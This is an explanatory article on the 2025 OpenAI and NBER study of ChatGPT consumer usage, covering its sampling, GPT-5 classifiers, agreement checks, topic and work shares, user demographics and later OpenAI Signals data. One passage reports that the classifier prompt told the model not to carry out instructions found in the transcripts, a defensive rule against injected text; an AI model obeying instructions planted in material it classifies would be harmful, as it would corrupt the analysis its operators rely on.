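# "How People Use ChatGPT": the 2025 OpenAI and NBER study of consumer usage

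## How the study was made

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were sending it 18 billion messages a week. The public knew little about what those messages were for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by having language models sort a large random sample of the messages by purpose, topic and intent, so that no researcher had to read them. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, published the study in September 2025 as a working paper, which economists use to get comments on research before it appears in a journal.

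The paper has seven authors. Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a Duke University professor, was OpenAI's first chief economist. Thomas Cunningham, Carl Yan Shan and Kevin Wadman worked at OpenAI, while Zoe Hitzig and Christopher Ong had posts at both OpenAI and Harvard. David Deming, a Harvard labour economist, is the only author with no OpenAI affiliation listed on the title page. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, and the authors offer their code on request.

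In 2024 Deming and two colleagues ran what he describes as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use. They copied the questions from the government's monthly labour survey and added their own about AI at the end. When Deming presented the results at OpenAI's offices, Chatterji proposed a joint study based on the company's internal data. Chatterji says in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded talk by the two men, that this visit took place in 2024, soon after he joined the company, but Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) dates it to the spring of 2025.

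Until then, the main evidence had come from surveys, which depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. When Deming, who lived in an undergraduate house at Harvard, asked students whether they used AI, they were sheepish but said that 80, 90 or 100% of their friends did. Surveys are also much better at measuring how many people use a chatbot than what they type into it. Two research teams had already classified real conversations, one from Anthropic's Claude and the other from Microsoft's Copilot. Chatterji and colleagues argue that their data better represent the average chatbot user because ChatGPT has far more users. That is a fair claim, but ChatGPT's users may still differ from people who prefer a rival product.

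### The data

The study measures usage in messages. A message is one prompt that a user sends to ChatGPT. A conversation is one chat session and may contain one message or hundreds.

"How People Use ChatGPT" measures growth using totals for ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch through July 2025. To learn how people used it, the researchers classified a random sample of about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Multiplying the sample's percentages by the totals gives volumes. Deming's estimate of more than 260 million learning-related messages a day, for instance, is the tutoring share, 10.2% of messages across the sample, multiplied by about 2.6 billion messages a day. For a smaller group of users, the researchers also used records of education and occupation to compare how people in different kinds of jobs use the product.

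OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives another number, 1.5 million conversations. Press accounts disagree about where this figure comes from. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the researchers drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Gordoni's *Are You Using This ChatGPT Hack?* attributes the 1.5 million messages to 130,000 users and extends the period to July 2025. Gordoni's version fits the method better. The researchers took one message from each conversation they sampled, so 1.1 million conversations should yield 1.1 million messages. The larger figure probably comes from a separate sample of about a dozen messages from each user whose education and occupation the researchers knew, in which case OpenAI used "conversations" loosely to mean messages.

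The classified sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals hold. Orland (2025) notes in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* that it leaves out the Business, Enterprise and Education tiers. Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT* describes the sampled users as logged-in adults who had not opted out of sharing their messages for training. The researchers also excluded users who had deleted their accounts or whose accounts OpenAI had deactivated or banned.

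These omissions probably bias the results. The sample understates work use because it excludes business accounts, and OpenAI gives the same warning about its later data. People who opt out of training may well include those who handle confidential material, and leaving them out would lower the work share further. Excluding minors removes much of the homework, though presumably not all, since a teenager can give a false age.

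### From a message to a percentage

Suppose a user pastes a draft email to a supplier into ChatGPT and asks whether the tone is right. A few messages later, the user types "make it less angry". That message could end up in the study as follows.

The researchers took a random sample of conversations and then picked one message at random from each, so every conversation counted equally, however long it was. If one chat had a single message about a recipe and another had 99 messages about code, this method would give the recipe half the weight, while a draw from all 100 messages would give it 1%. OpenAI says in *Download data and methodology*, the notes to a later data programme called OpenAI Signals, that Signals samples messages directly and that some of its shares differ from the paper's as a result.

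Next, according to OpenAI's Signals notes, an internal language model removes identifying information, and the company separates the text from the user's account. The supplier's name and the user's signature should both disappear in this step.

The researchers attached up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation to each message being labelled, because a request like "make it less angry" could refer to an email, a poem or a picture. Deming explains in his newsletter, Forked Lightning, that this was a compromise between labelling single messages and labelling whole conversations. Whole conversations offer the most context, but many people keep one chat going and jump between subjects, so a single label for all of it would mean little.

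The message then goes to the classifiers. Each classifier is a language model with written instructions to put each message into one of a fixed set of categories. Deming says the model was GPT-5, and OpenAI has since published the instructions for most of the classifiers. For the work classifier, the researchers asked whether the last message seemed "likely to be related to doing some work/employment", and the model had to answer 1 or 0. They gave a request to rewrite an HR complaint as an example of work and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. They also told the model not to carry out any instructions in the transcript.

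The email to a supplier would get a 1, but the same four words would probably get a 0 if the user were writing to a landlord. The model had no information about the user's job or schooling, although Deming thinks that information would probably have improved its guesses. The prompt also doesn't mention study, so a student's essay most likely counts as non-work.

Other classifiers label the same message along different lines:

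- **Intent.** Asking means seeking information or advice, Doing means requesting a finished output such as a draft or code, and Expressing covers messages that do neither. The request about the email is Doing.
- **Topic.** The model chooses among 24 labels, which the authors combine into broad groups. Here the label is editing text that the user provided, and the group is Writing.
- **Work activity.** The model looks for the closest match among 332 activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, or answers that none is clear. "Edit written materials or documents" would fit.
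- **Interaction quality.** The model guesses from the conversation whether the user seems satisfied.

The work-activity labels fit some messages only loosely. The study groups the 332 activities into 41 general ones by following O*NET's hierarchy, which places document editing under "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". A request to soften an email can therefore count as decision-making. One worked example in the prompt is the query "french revolution causes", which the model is supposed to label as researching historical or social issues, although it looks much more like homework than part of a job.

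After classification, the researchers counted the labels, and the email's labels made a tiny contribution to several percentages. Chatterji and colleagues say that no human saw the email. That promise covers this study, not all of OpenAI's work. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real users' prompts to improve its models. The prompts go through a filter first, but it can miss personal details.

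### The data clean room

Occupation and education data raised a harder privacy problem, because a job title combined with a set of messages may be enough to identify someone. The researchers analyzed these records in a data clean room, a secure system that returns only totals for groups of users. According to a summary from Harvard, an outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. Each group had to include at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The researchers could learn what managers as a group use ChatGPT for, but could not look up a particular manager.

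In his table of work activities by occupation, Deming put an X wherever a cell held too few observations to meet the privacy threshold. For many occupations, the table gives the one or two most common activities, followed only by X's. The study therefore shows the most frequent uses in a broad occupation but little about the uses that distinguish, for example, nurses from accountants. The matched users also include only people with usable employment records, who may differ from those without them.

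### Checking the classifiers

Nobody could read the study's messages to check their labels, so the researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share for research. In-house annotators labelled a set of WildChat messages by hand, and the researchers compared those labels with the classifiers' labels for the same messages.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

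κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two people each label 30% of messages as work and the rest as non-work, and they agree on 85% of the messages. By chance alone they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The teaching notes *Inter-Annotator Agreement* reproduce the paper's results:

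| Classifier | Messages | Kappa, human with human | Kappa, classifier with commonest human label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or non-work | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 (0.72–0.92) |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) |
| Broad topic | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 (0.46–0.65) |
| O*NET, 332 activities | 100 | 0.37 | none |
| O*NET, 41 general activities | 100 | 0.36 | none |
| Interaction quality | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 (0.01–0.27) |

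The O*NET rows have no final figure, apparently because only two people labelled those messages, so there was no most common label when they disagreed. The other rows must have had at least three raters.

The classifier's 0.83 in the top row measures its agreement with the most common label among several people, which is steadier than any one person's label and so easier to match. It therefore doesn't show that the classifier did better than people, who scored 0.66. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for groups of raters, gives a fairer comparison. For work, it was 0.66 among the humans and 0.68 with the classifier added as another rater, so the classifier behaved much like a human annotator. For the O*NET activities, adding the classifier raised it from 0.34 to 0.47, which means that the model agreed with the two people more than they agreed with each other.

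For interaction quality, the annotators barely agreed with one another about whether a user was satisfied, and the classifier agreed with them little more than would be expected by chance. This test gives almost no support to the claim in OpenAI's announcement that Asking is a "highly rated" category, or to the similar point Deming made in the talk with Chatterji.

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that 149 items are a tiny basis for classifying millions of messages, and that the annotators often disagreed. The precision of a kappa depends on the number of items tested, not on how many messages are classified afterwards, and an interval of 0.72 to 0.92 is good enough to show that the work classifier labels messages roughly as people do. The disagreement among annotators matters more, because it suggests that some of the categories have no clear boundaries. The critic's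 example is someone learning Python, who may be preparing for a new career or enjoying a hobby.

Kappa also doesn't measure which way the errors run, which matters a great deal in a study of percentages. The same error rates can distort a percentage by different amounts, depending on its true value. For example, a classifier might mislabel 10% of work messages and 10% of non-work messages. If half of all messages are really for work, the mistakes cancel and the classifier reports 50%. If the true share is 30%, it reports 34%, and if the true share is 15%, it reports 22%. A real fall from 50% to 30% would therefore look like a fall from 50% to 34%.

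WildChat's population differs from ChatGPT's. Its conversations come from two other chatbots built on the same underlying technology, and its users knew they were sharing them. Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of 458 WildChat queries, in which 21% were creative writing and role-play and 15% were work or business. The study classed 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 as work-related, but the two teams defined their categories differently, so the comparison is only a rough guide. beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?* quotes the *Post* as reporting that researchers consider WildChat largely representative of chatbot use. Plain requests such as "shorten this paragraph" should be equally easy to classify in both datasets, but messages whose purpose depends on who is writing may not be.

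Statisticians can correct this kind of problem by having people label a random portion of the actual sample, then using the errors they find to adjust the machine's totals. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *How people use ChatGPT*, says the authors could not do this because of the decision not to look at users' conversations. It calls public data the next best thing.

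## What the messages were for

### Work and non-work

Messages unrelated to work made up 53% of all messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 73% in June 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives the corresponding daily volumes.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
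| Non-work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Work messages fell from 47% of the total (213/451) to 27% (716/2,627) in a year. Their number more than tripled, but the number of other messages grew faster.

Classifier errors probably don't explain the shift. If the classifier mislabeled 10% of the messages in each category, the measured fall from 47% to 27% would mean a larger true fall, from about 46% to 21%.

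Non-work use might have grown because new users were less interested in work than the early adopters, or because existing users changed their habits. To tell which, the researchers grouped users by when they had signed up. More than two thirds of that growth took place within these groups, so changing habits mattered more than the arrival of new people. However, a group's habits can seem to change when only its active membership does. If an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, for example, their work messages move to business accounts, which the sample leaves out, while their personal messages stay in the sample.

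Most research on AI and the economy is about productivity in paid jobs, but Chatterji and colleagues argue from these findings that AI's effect outside paid work is "on a similar scale and possibly larger". Economists call unpaid work such as cooking, repairs and childcare "home production". Someone who fixes a tap with ChatGPT's help benefits, but GDP does not record the benefit because it mostly counts what people buy and sell.

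The argument about the messages' value is based on their number, but the classifiers do not measure value. At June 2025 volumes, non-work messages would match work messages in total value if the average non-work message were worth 37% as much as the average work message. That is plausible, but counting messages gives a question about a celebrity's age the same weight as one about a contract.

### Topics

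Three broad topics account for nearly 80% of the messages in the whole sample, which runs from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical Guidance makes up 28.3%, Writing 28.1% and Seeking Information 21.3%.

Practical Guidance covers tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and health, fitness and beauty. Seeking Information covers facts, products and recipes, and is the closest substitute for a web search. The researchers separate the two because guidance is interactive. For example, ChatGPT can adapt a workout plan to the user and revise it if the user complains. The distinction is less clear in OpenAI's instructions for the classifier, where "How do black holes work?" is an example of tutoring but "What is regenerative agriculture?" is an example of seeking specific information. A step-by-step guide to making sushi counts as Seeking Information because it is a recipe, while advice on replacing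 a flat tyre counts as Practical Guidance. The total for the two topics is therefore more reliable than the split between them.

Tutoring and teaching make up 10.2% of messages, and their share rises and falls with the school year. But this share is a poor measure of schoolwork because it includes questions adults ask out of curiosity, such as those about black holes, and excludes some obvious homework. The study's instructions for classifying messages put "Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln" under Writing and solving 2x + 5 = 15 under Technical Help.

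Writing was the main use at work, making up about 40% of work messages in June 2025. National Review repeats the paper's estimate that in about two thirds of Writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to modify their own text, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it. That estimate may be somewhat high. "More than half" is safer, because editing (10.6% of all messages) and translation (4.5%) together make up 54% of Writing. The researchers apparently reached two thirds by also counting the label for arguments and summaries, but the instructions limit that label to topics the user has not provided in detail, and give the Lincoln essay as an example.

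Computer programming accounts for only 4.2% of messages, less than Deming expected. The figures exclude the use of specialised coding tools, including OpenAI's own Codex, so this share is a poor measure of how much programmers use AI. Technical Help, the broad topic that combines programming with mathematics and data analysis, was about 5% of all messages in June 2025 but 10% of work messages.

The mix of messages changed quickly between mid-2024 and mid-2025. United Nations University reports that Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24% of messages while Writing fell from 36% to 24%, though Deming gives 34% as the starting point for Writing. Technical Help fell from 12% to 5%. Multimedia rose from 2% to over 7%, which eDiscovery Today links to the image-generation features released in April 2025. As with work, use grew even in categories whose share fell. Total volume grew more than fivefold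 over about the same period, so Writing messages more than tripled and Technical Help messages roughly doubled.

### Asking, Doing and Expressing

The topic of a message doesn't show whether someone is using ChatGPT as a co-worker that completes tasks or as an adviser that helps them complete their own, so "How People Use ChatGPT" also classifies messages by intent. The classifier's instructions give "What's the difference between correlation and causation?" as an example of Asking and "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of Doing. "I'm so happy about my promotion!" would be Expressing, since it requests nothing.

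Over the whole sample, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Asking and Doing had roughly equal shares in mid-2024, but by mid-2025 Asking had reached 52%. Expressing had also grown, so its share must have been above the 11% average, leaving less than 37% for Doing.

Much of the rise in Asking seems to reflect the growth of Seeking Information, since about 90% of messages in that topic are Asking. If that proportion held all year, the topic's ten-point rise alone would have added nine points to Asking, more than Asking gained in total. About 70% of Practical Guidance messages are also Asking, while Technical Help divides evenly between Asking and Doing, and about 80% of Multimedia is Doing.

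Unlike messages overall, work messages are more often Doing than Asking. eDiscovery Today reports that 56% of them are Doing, 35% Asking and 9% Expressing. Requests for written output alone make up about 35% of work messages, roughly the same share as Asking.

The breadth of the Asking category complicates the paper's main economic claim, that ChatGPT creates value through "decision support". Under the classifier's instructions, a question counts as Asking if the answer would leave the user better informed, even when there is no decision to make. One of the examples is "Who was president after Lincoln?" The Asking share therefore measures how often people want to know something. Showing whether the answers improve their decisions would require evidence about what they did next.

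*How People Use ChatGPT* also considers user satisfaction. The study did not survey users but inferred satisfaction from their next message in the same conversation, labelling each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown, as Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains. A reply of "thanks, that's perfect" would presumably be Good, and "no, that's wrong" would be Bad. By mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was about seven to one for Self-Expression, the broad topic that includes personal reflection, small talk and role-play, but only about two to one for Technical Help and Multimedia. Asking scored higher than Doing.

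The classifier barely agreed with human annotators about satisfaction, with a kappa of 0.14, so these ratios deserve little weight. eDiscovery Today reports that direct user feedback also favoured Asking. That feedback doesn't depend on the classifier, but it comes only from people who chose to give a rating.

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction might favour Asking because its errors can be harder to notice. A user who receives a false date may thank ChatGPT for it, whereas one whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong and is likely to complain.

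### Companionship

The label Relationships and Personal Reflection covers 1.9% of messages in the study. It is the study's nearest label to therapy and companionship, which a 2025 Harvard Business Review article by Marc Zao-Sanders ranked as the most common use of generative AI.

The two rankings use very different data. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, quotes Zao-Sanders's description of his method as "expert-driven curation of public discourse, sourced primarily from Reddit forums". People post about experiences that seem worth discussing, so they are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that shortened an email. Forum posts can show that a use exists and matters to people, but not how common it is. A random sample of messages is much better evidence of that.

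Still, 1.9% is not a clean measure of companionship. The label includes practical questions, such as what to do for a tenth wedding anniversary. It also misses some messages that most people would call companionship:

- "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" is an example of games and role-play, a separate label with 0.4% of messages.
- "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" is an example of greetings and chitchat.
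- A request for tips on reducing stress is an example of health and self-care.

Drawing these boundaries differently could change the figure a good deal, but the Harvard Business Review ranking would still be wrong, at least by number of messages. Relationships and role-play together make up 2.3% of messages, less than a quarter of the share for tutoring.

Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal feelings, but with about 2.6 billion messages a day, that comes to roughly 50 million. The true number could be higher if emotional conversations run longer than average, because the study gave every conversation equal weight regardless of length.

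The 1.9% is a share of messages, and the share of users who sent them could be much higher or lower. Users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million. If each person who sent such messages sent one a week, they would number 340 million, nearly half of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. If each sent 100 a week, they would number 3.4 million, or about 0.5%.

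In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues, and that very heavy use was correlated with more self-reported signs of dependence. Heavy use may lead to dependence, or people already inclined to depend on a chatbot may use it more. Many other people may still turn to ChatGPT for comfort now and then, but the people with the most at stake seem to be few, and an average over all messages barely reflects their use.

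### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI has continued the series in OpenAI Signals, which uses the study's classifier prompts. The first version covered 100,000 messages a month. Version 3.0, released on October 26, 2026, covers one million a month from July 2024 to September 2026. The messages come from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). The data again exclude business accounts, and also Codex, so they probably understate technical use too.

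The main trends in topics have continued. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that Practical Guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. It reached 28.1% of messages in September 2026, up from 26.1% in July 2024. Seeking Information has grown less than the study suggested, to about one in five messages (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*).

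The table compares the study with Signals. The study's mid-year figures for work are for June.

| Share of messages | Study, mid-2024 | Signals, July 2024 | Study, mid-2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 47% | 51.6% | 27% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 36% | 34.1% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Technical Help | 12% | 13.5% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 2.0% | over 7% | 8.8% |

The top row has work at 27% of messages in June 2025 and 32.2% in September 2026, but this may not be a real recovery, because the two figures come from different series that already differed in 2024. The study has work at 47% in June 2024, and Signals has it at 51.6% in July. The work share was falling over the year as a whole, so a real jump of more than four points in one month is unlikely.

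Sampling error can't explain the gap either. The study sampled about 80,000 messages a month on average, so the margin of error on a share like this is less than half a percentage point.

The sampling method is a more likely cause. Signals samples messages directly, so long conversations carry more weight than they did in the study. If people at work tend to go back and forth over a draft or a spreadsheet, their conversations will be longer, and Signals will show a higher work share. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI also revised the figures for earlier months when it enlarged the sample from 300,000 messages to a million. Even the older Signals releases therefore do not exactly match the new one.

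The best test is to compare the two series for June 2025, using the monthly file that OpenAI offers for download. If work's share in Signals is near 27% for that month, it has since recovered; if it is near 32%, it has hardly changed. The gap between the series in 2024 favours the second possibility, because adding the same four or five points to the study's 27% gives about 32%, almost exactly the September 2026 figure. Until someone compares the June 2025 figures, the rise from 27% to 32.2% is not evidence of a recovery.

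Within Signals, which uses a consistent method, the work share fell by 19 points in 26 months. The work share also varies widely by plan. Rijo reports that in September 2026 about a quarter of messages on the Free plan were for work, compared with 42.4% on Go, a low-cost subscription. A change in how many people are on each plan, or in how much they use it, could therefore move the overall work share even if the share within each plan stayed the same.

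## Who was using ChatGPT

The mix of messages depends partly on who sends them, and ChatGPT's users changed a great deal in its first three years while their number grew very quickly. In July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly active users (people who had sent at least one message in the past week), who each sent about 26 messages a week on average.

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. By the end of July it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). On November 2, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, which was 200 million higher than two months earlier according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The latest count, from early December 2026, is just over 1.2 billion, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI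 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ChatGPT therefore has about 70% more weekly users than when the study's data ended.

### Old users and new ones

Growth came from existing users as well as new sign-ups. The earliest adopters remained the heaviest users, but people who had joined at different times all began sending more messages from late 2024. Deming takes this as a sign that the product had improved, not that a different kind of person had joined.

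The timing supports him. If people had only needed practice, each group's use would have risen at a different time, and those who joined in early 2023 would have been well ahead of those who joined in mid-2024. Instead, use rose in every group at once, which more likely reflects a change in the product or an outside cause, such as employers and teachers becoming more relaxed about AI. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) points to a further jump in about March and April 2025 and links it to OpenAI's release of its o3 model then. New image-generation features arrived at about the same time, so the chart doesn't show which mattered more.

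Practice probably plays a part too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, and finds that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The data ended on May 31, so only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months, and the figure is based on about six weeks of sign-ups. The product also changed during those months, which could explain some of the increase. The same users had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months, but that count is cumulative and cannot fall.

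### Gender

OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. They used public lists, including the World Gender Name Dictionary and US Social Security records of popular names, to classify each name as typically masculine, typically feminine or uncertain. They excluded the uncertain names and calculated the masculine and feminine shares of the rest.

In the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, around 80% of weekly active users whose names could be classified as masculine or feminine had typically masculine names. OpenAI estimates that the share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025.

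The method cannot identify people whose gender differs from the one usually associated with their name, or classify users who sign up as "Sunshine" or with initials. It also works better in some places than others. Many Sikh first names, for example, are given to both men and women. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) says that the measure can indicate broad trends but is not a scientifically accurate way to assess use by gender.

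Women's 52% majority is so small that counting the users with uncertain names could easily reverse it. If a third of users had uncertain names and 60% of those users were men, women would make up 48% of all users (0.52 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3). Uncertain names could not explain the rise from about 20% to 52% unless that group had also changed enormously, so the evidence that the gap narrowed is much stronger than the evidence that women are now ahead.

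OpenAI Signals shows similar results but counts messages instead of people. Rijo reports that users with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. Signals treats a name as gendered only if at least 95% of people with it share a gender, and OpenAI's notes describe the result as "not self-identified gender". The shares differ widely between countries. According to OpenAI, feminine names have a much larger share than masculine names in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while the masculine share is highest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali.

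In the study, users with typically feminine names were more likely to send messages about Writing and Practical Guidance, while those with typically masculine names were more likely to use ChatGPT for Technical Help, Seeking Information and Multimedia. The growing share of women can explain only a small part of the fall in Technical Help. In Signals, the share of messages from users with typically masculine names dropped from 57.8% to 48.2%. Even if women had sent no technical messages, that change would have reduced Technical Help only from 13.5% of messages to about 11.3%. The actual figure in September 2026 was 4.6%.

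### Age

Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages in the study. Their share of users could be different, because some people send more messages than others. For example, if young adults were 30% of users and each sent twice as many messages as an older person, they would send 46% of the total. About 23% of messages from users under 26 were work-related, and the share rose with age.

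In Signals, people aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9% to 2.7%. These figures are a safer guide to the trend than a comparison with the study's 46%, because the study's youngest band includes 25-year-olds and its sampling method differs. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) also reports a shift towards older users, with people aged 35 and over sending a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country. Their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

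Young users were sending far more messages than before, even though their share fell by a quarter over two years. Total volume grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025 alone.

### Richer and poorer countries

Chatterji and colleagues also found higher growth in lower-income countries. They divided each country's number of weekly active users by its number of internet users, sorted countries into ten equal groups by GDP per person, and compared each group's figures for May 2024 and May 2025.

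The adoption rate here is the share of internet users who use ChatGPT. If a country has 100 million people, of whom 30 million are online and 3 million use ChatGPT, its adoption rate is 10%, but only 3% of the whole population uses ChatGPT. Dividing by internet users makes sense for studying how a website spreads, but it leaves out the people with the least access.

Adoption roughly tripled in the richest tenth of countries and grew five- to sixfold in countries in the middle of the income range. OpenAI claimed in its announcement that growth rates in the poorest countries were "over 4x those in the highest income countries", but did not give the calculation. Tripling is growth of 200%, so a rate four times as high would be 800%, or a ninefold increase.

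Growth this fast can still leave a wide gap when it starts from a low base. Suppose 10% of internet users in a rich country use ChatGPT, against 1% in a poor one. A year later, adoption has tripled to 30% in the rich country and grown ninefold to 9% in the poor one. The rich country's rate was ten times the poor country's and is now just over three times, so the poor country is catching up in relative terms. But the gap has grown from 9 percentage points to 21.

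Much of OpenAI's 2026 data has the same limitation. Since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But OpenAI compares each region only with its own starting point, so the charts don't show how far apart the regions are. In August OpenAI reported that "the adoption gap is closing", based on country rankings by messages per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most between the first and second quarters of 2026, but a country can rise in the rankings by overtaking the countries just above it while the leaders pull further ahead.

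The language figures are more informative because they measure levels. By June 2026 more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Outside researchers have begun to study what people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan ask for, using chats donated by users there.

### Education and occupation

Among users whose education and occupation the researchers could match in the data clean room, work accounted for 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with only a bachelor's and 48% from those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved these differences, but they remained statistically significant.

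Differences between occupations were wider, as the figures quoted in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* show.

| Occupation | Work-related share of all messages | Technical Help share of work messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-related | 57% | 37% |
| Management and business | 50% | about 8% |
| Engineering and science | 48% | 16% |
| Other professional, such as education and health care | 44% | about 8% |
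| Non-professional | 40% | about 8% |

Every group in the table has a work share well above the 27% for all users in June 2025, partly because the matched sample includes earlier months, when work use was more common. The sample also consists of people with employment records, who are less likely to be students or retired. The differences between occupations are therefore more informative than the shares themselves.

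Writing accounted for about half of work messages in management and business (52%), in non-professional jobs (50%) and in the other professions (49%). The balance between Asking and Doing varied more. Asking made up 47% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs but only 32% from those in non-professional ones, though the difference shrank somewhat after adjustment. The paper presents this as evidence that highly paid professionals use ChatGPT more for advice than to do tasks for them.

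### Work activities and decision support

"How People Use ChatGPT" argues that ChatGPT provides decision support, which it considers especially important in jobs that depend on knowledge. Much of the evidence comes from matching messages to O*NET activities. About 81% of work-related messages fell into two broad sets of activities. One is obtaining, documenting and interpreting information, and the other is making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively.

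"Making Decisions and Solving Problems" ranked first or second in every occupation with enough data to report at least two activities. Deming found some of the results extremely surprising. In sales jobs, decision-making was more common than selling or influencing others, and in education it was more common than teaching.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Deming co-wrote, suggests a less interesting explanation. It measured the same thing with a nationally representative online survey of US workers. Each worker gave a detailed occupation and was shown its ten most important tasks according to O*NET. Workers marked the tasks they regularly did, and then those for which they had used generative AI. This part of the survey ran four times between August 2025 and May 2026.

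They compared the survey results with task data from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot conversations. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the chat logs differed from one another as well as from the survey. Use was also more concentrated in the chat logs, where the ten most common tasks made up between 46% and 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey.

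Bick and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how classifiers assign tasks. An O*NET task usually combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tighten a clause, the matching task may be drafting legal documents, but a classifier given only the text is likely to assign a generic task. In their comparison, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

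This criticism weakens the case for decision support. If a classifier has no information about a user's job and tends to choose generic activities, the same few activities will rank highest in almost every occupation, which is what the study found.

The survey has its own biases, however. Workers could choose only from the ten tasks on their list, so most could not report editing, even if they did a lot of it. A worker who used AI for a task once counted the same as one who used it fifty times, whereas every use counts in the chat logs. The survey also covers all generative AI tools, including accounts provided by employers. Some disagreement would remain even if every classifier worked perfectly, and according to the paper, the two kinds of measure differ conceptually. They agree better on broader activities, since earlier rounds of the survey also found writing to be the most common use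 at work.

OpenAI has since tried to separate generic work from work that belongs to a particular job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of US users' work messages concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's own, and that these made up 43.5% of all occupation-specific messages. Together, the two figures imply that about 39% of work messages were specific to any occupation. The rest were too generic to place, which fits the argument that detailed job tasks are a poor way to describe most chats.

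The October 2026 release of Signals nevertheless continues the O*NET approach, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Deming co-authored the dataset. Decision-making and problem-solving was again the largest general activity in the United States, at 21.6% of work messages in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of thinking creatively at 15.6% and documenting information at 11.8% (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Its share in Germany was 19.4%. These rankings are open to the same objection as the study's.

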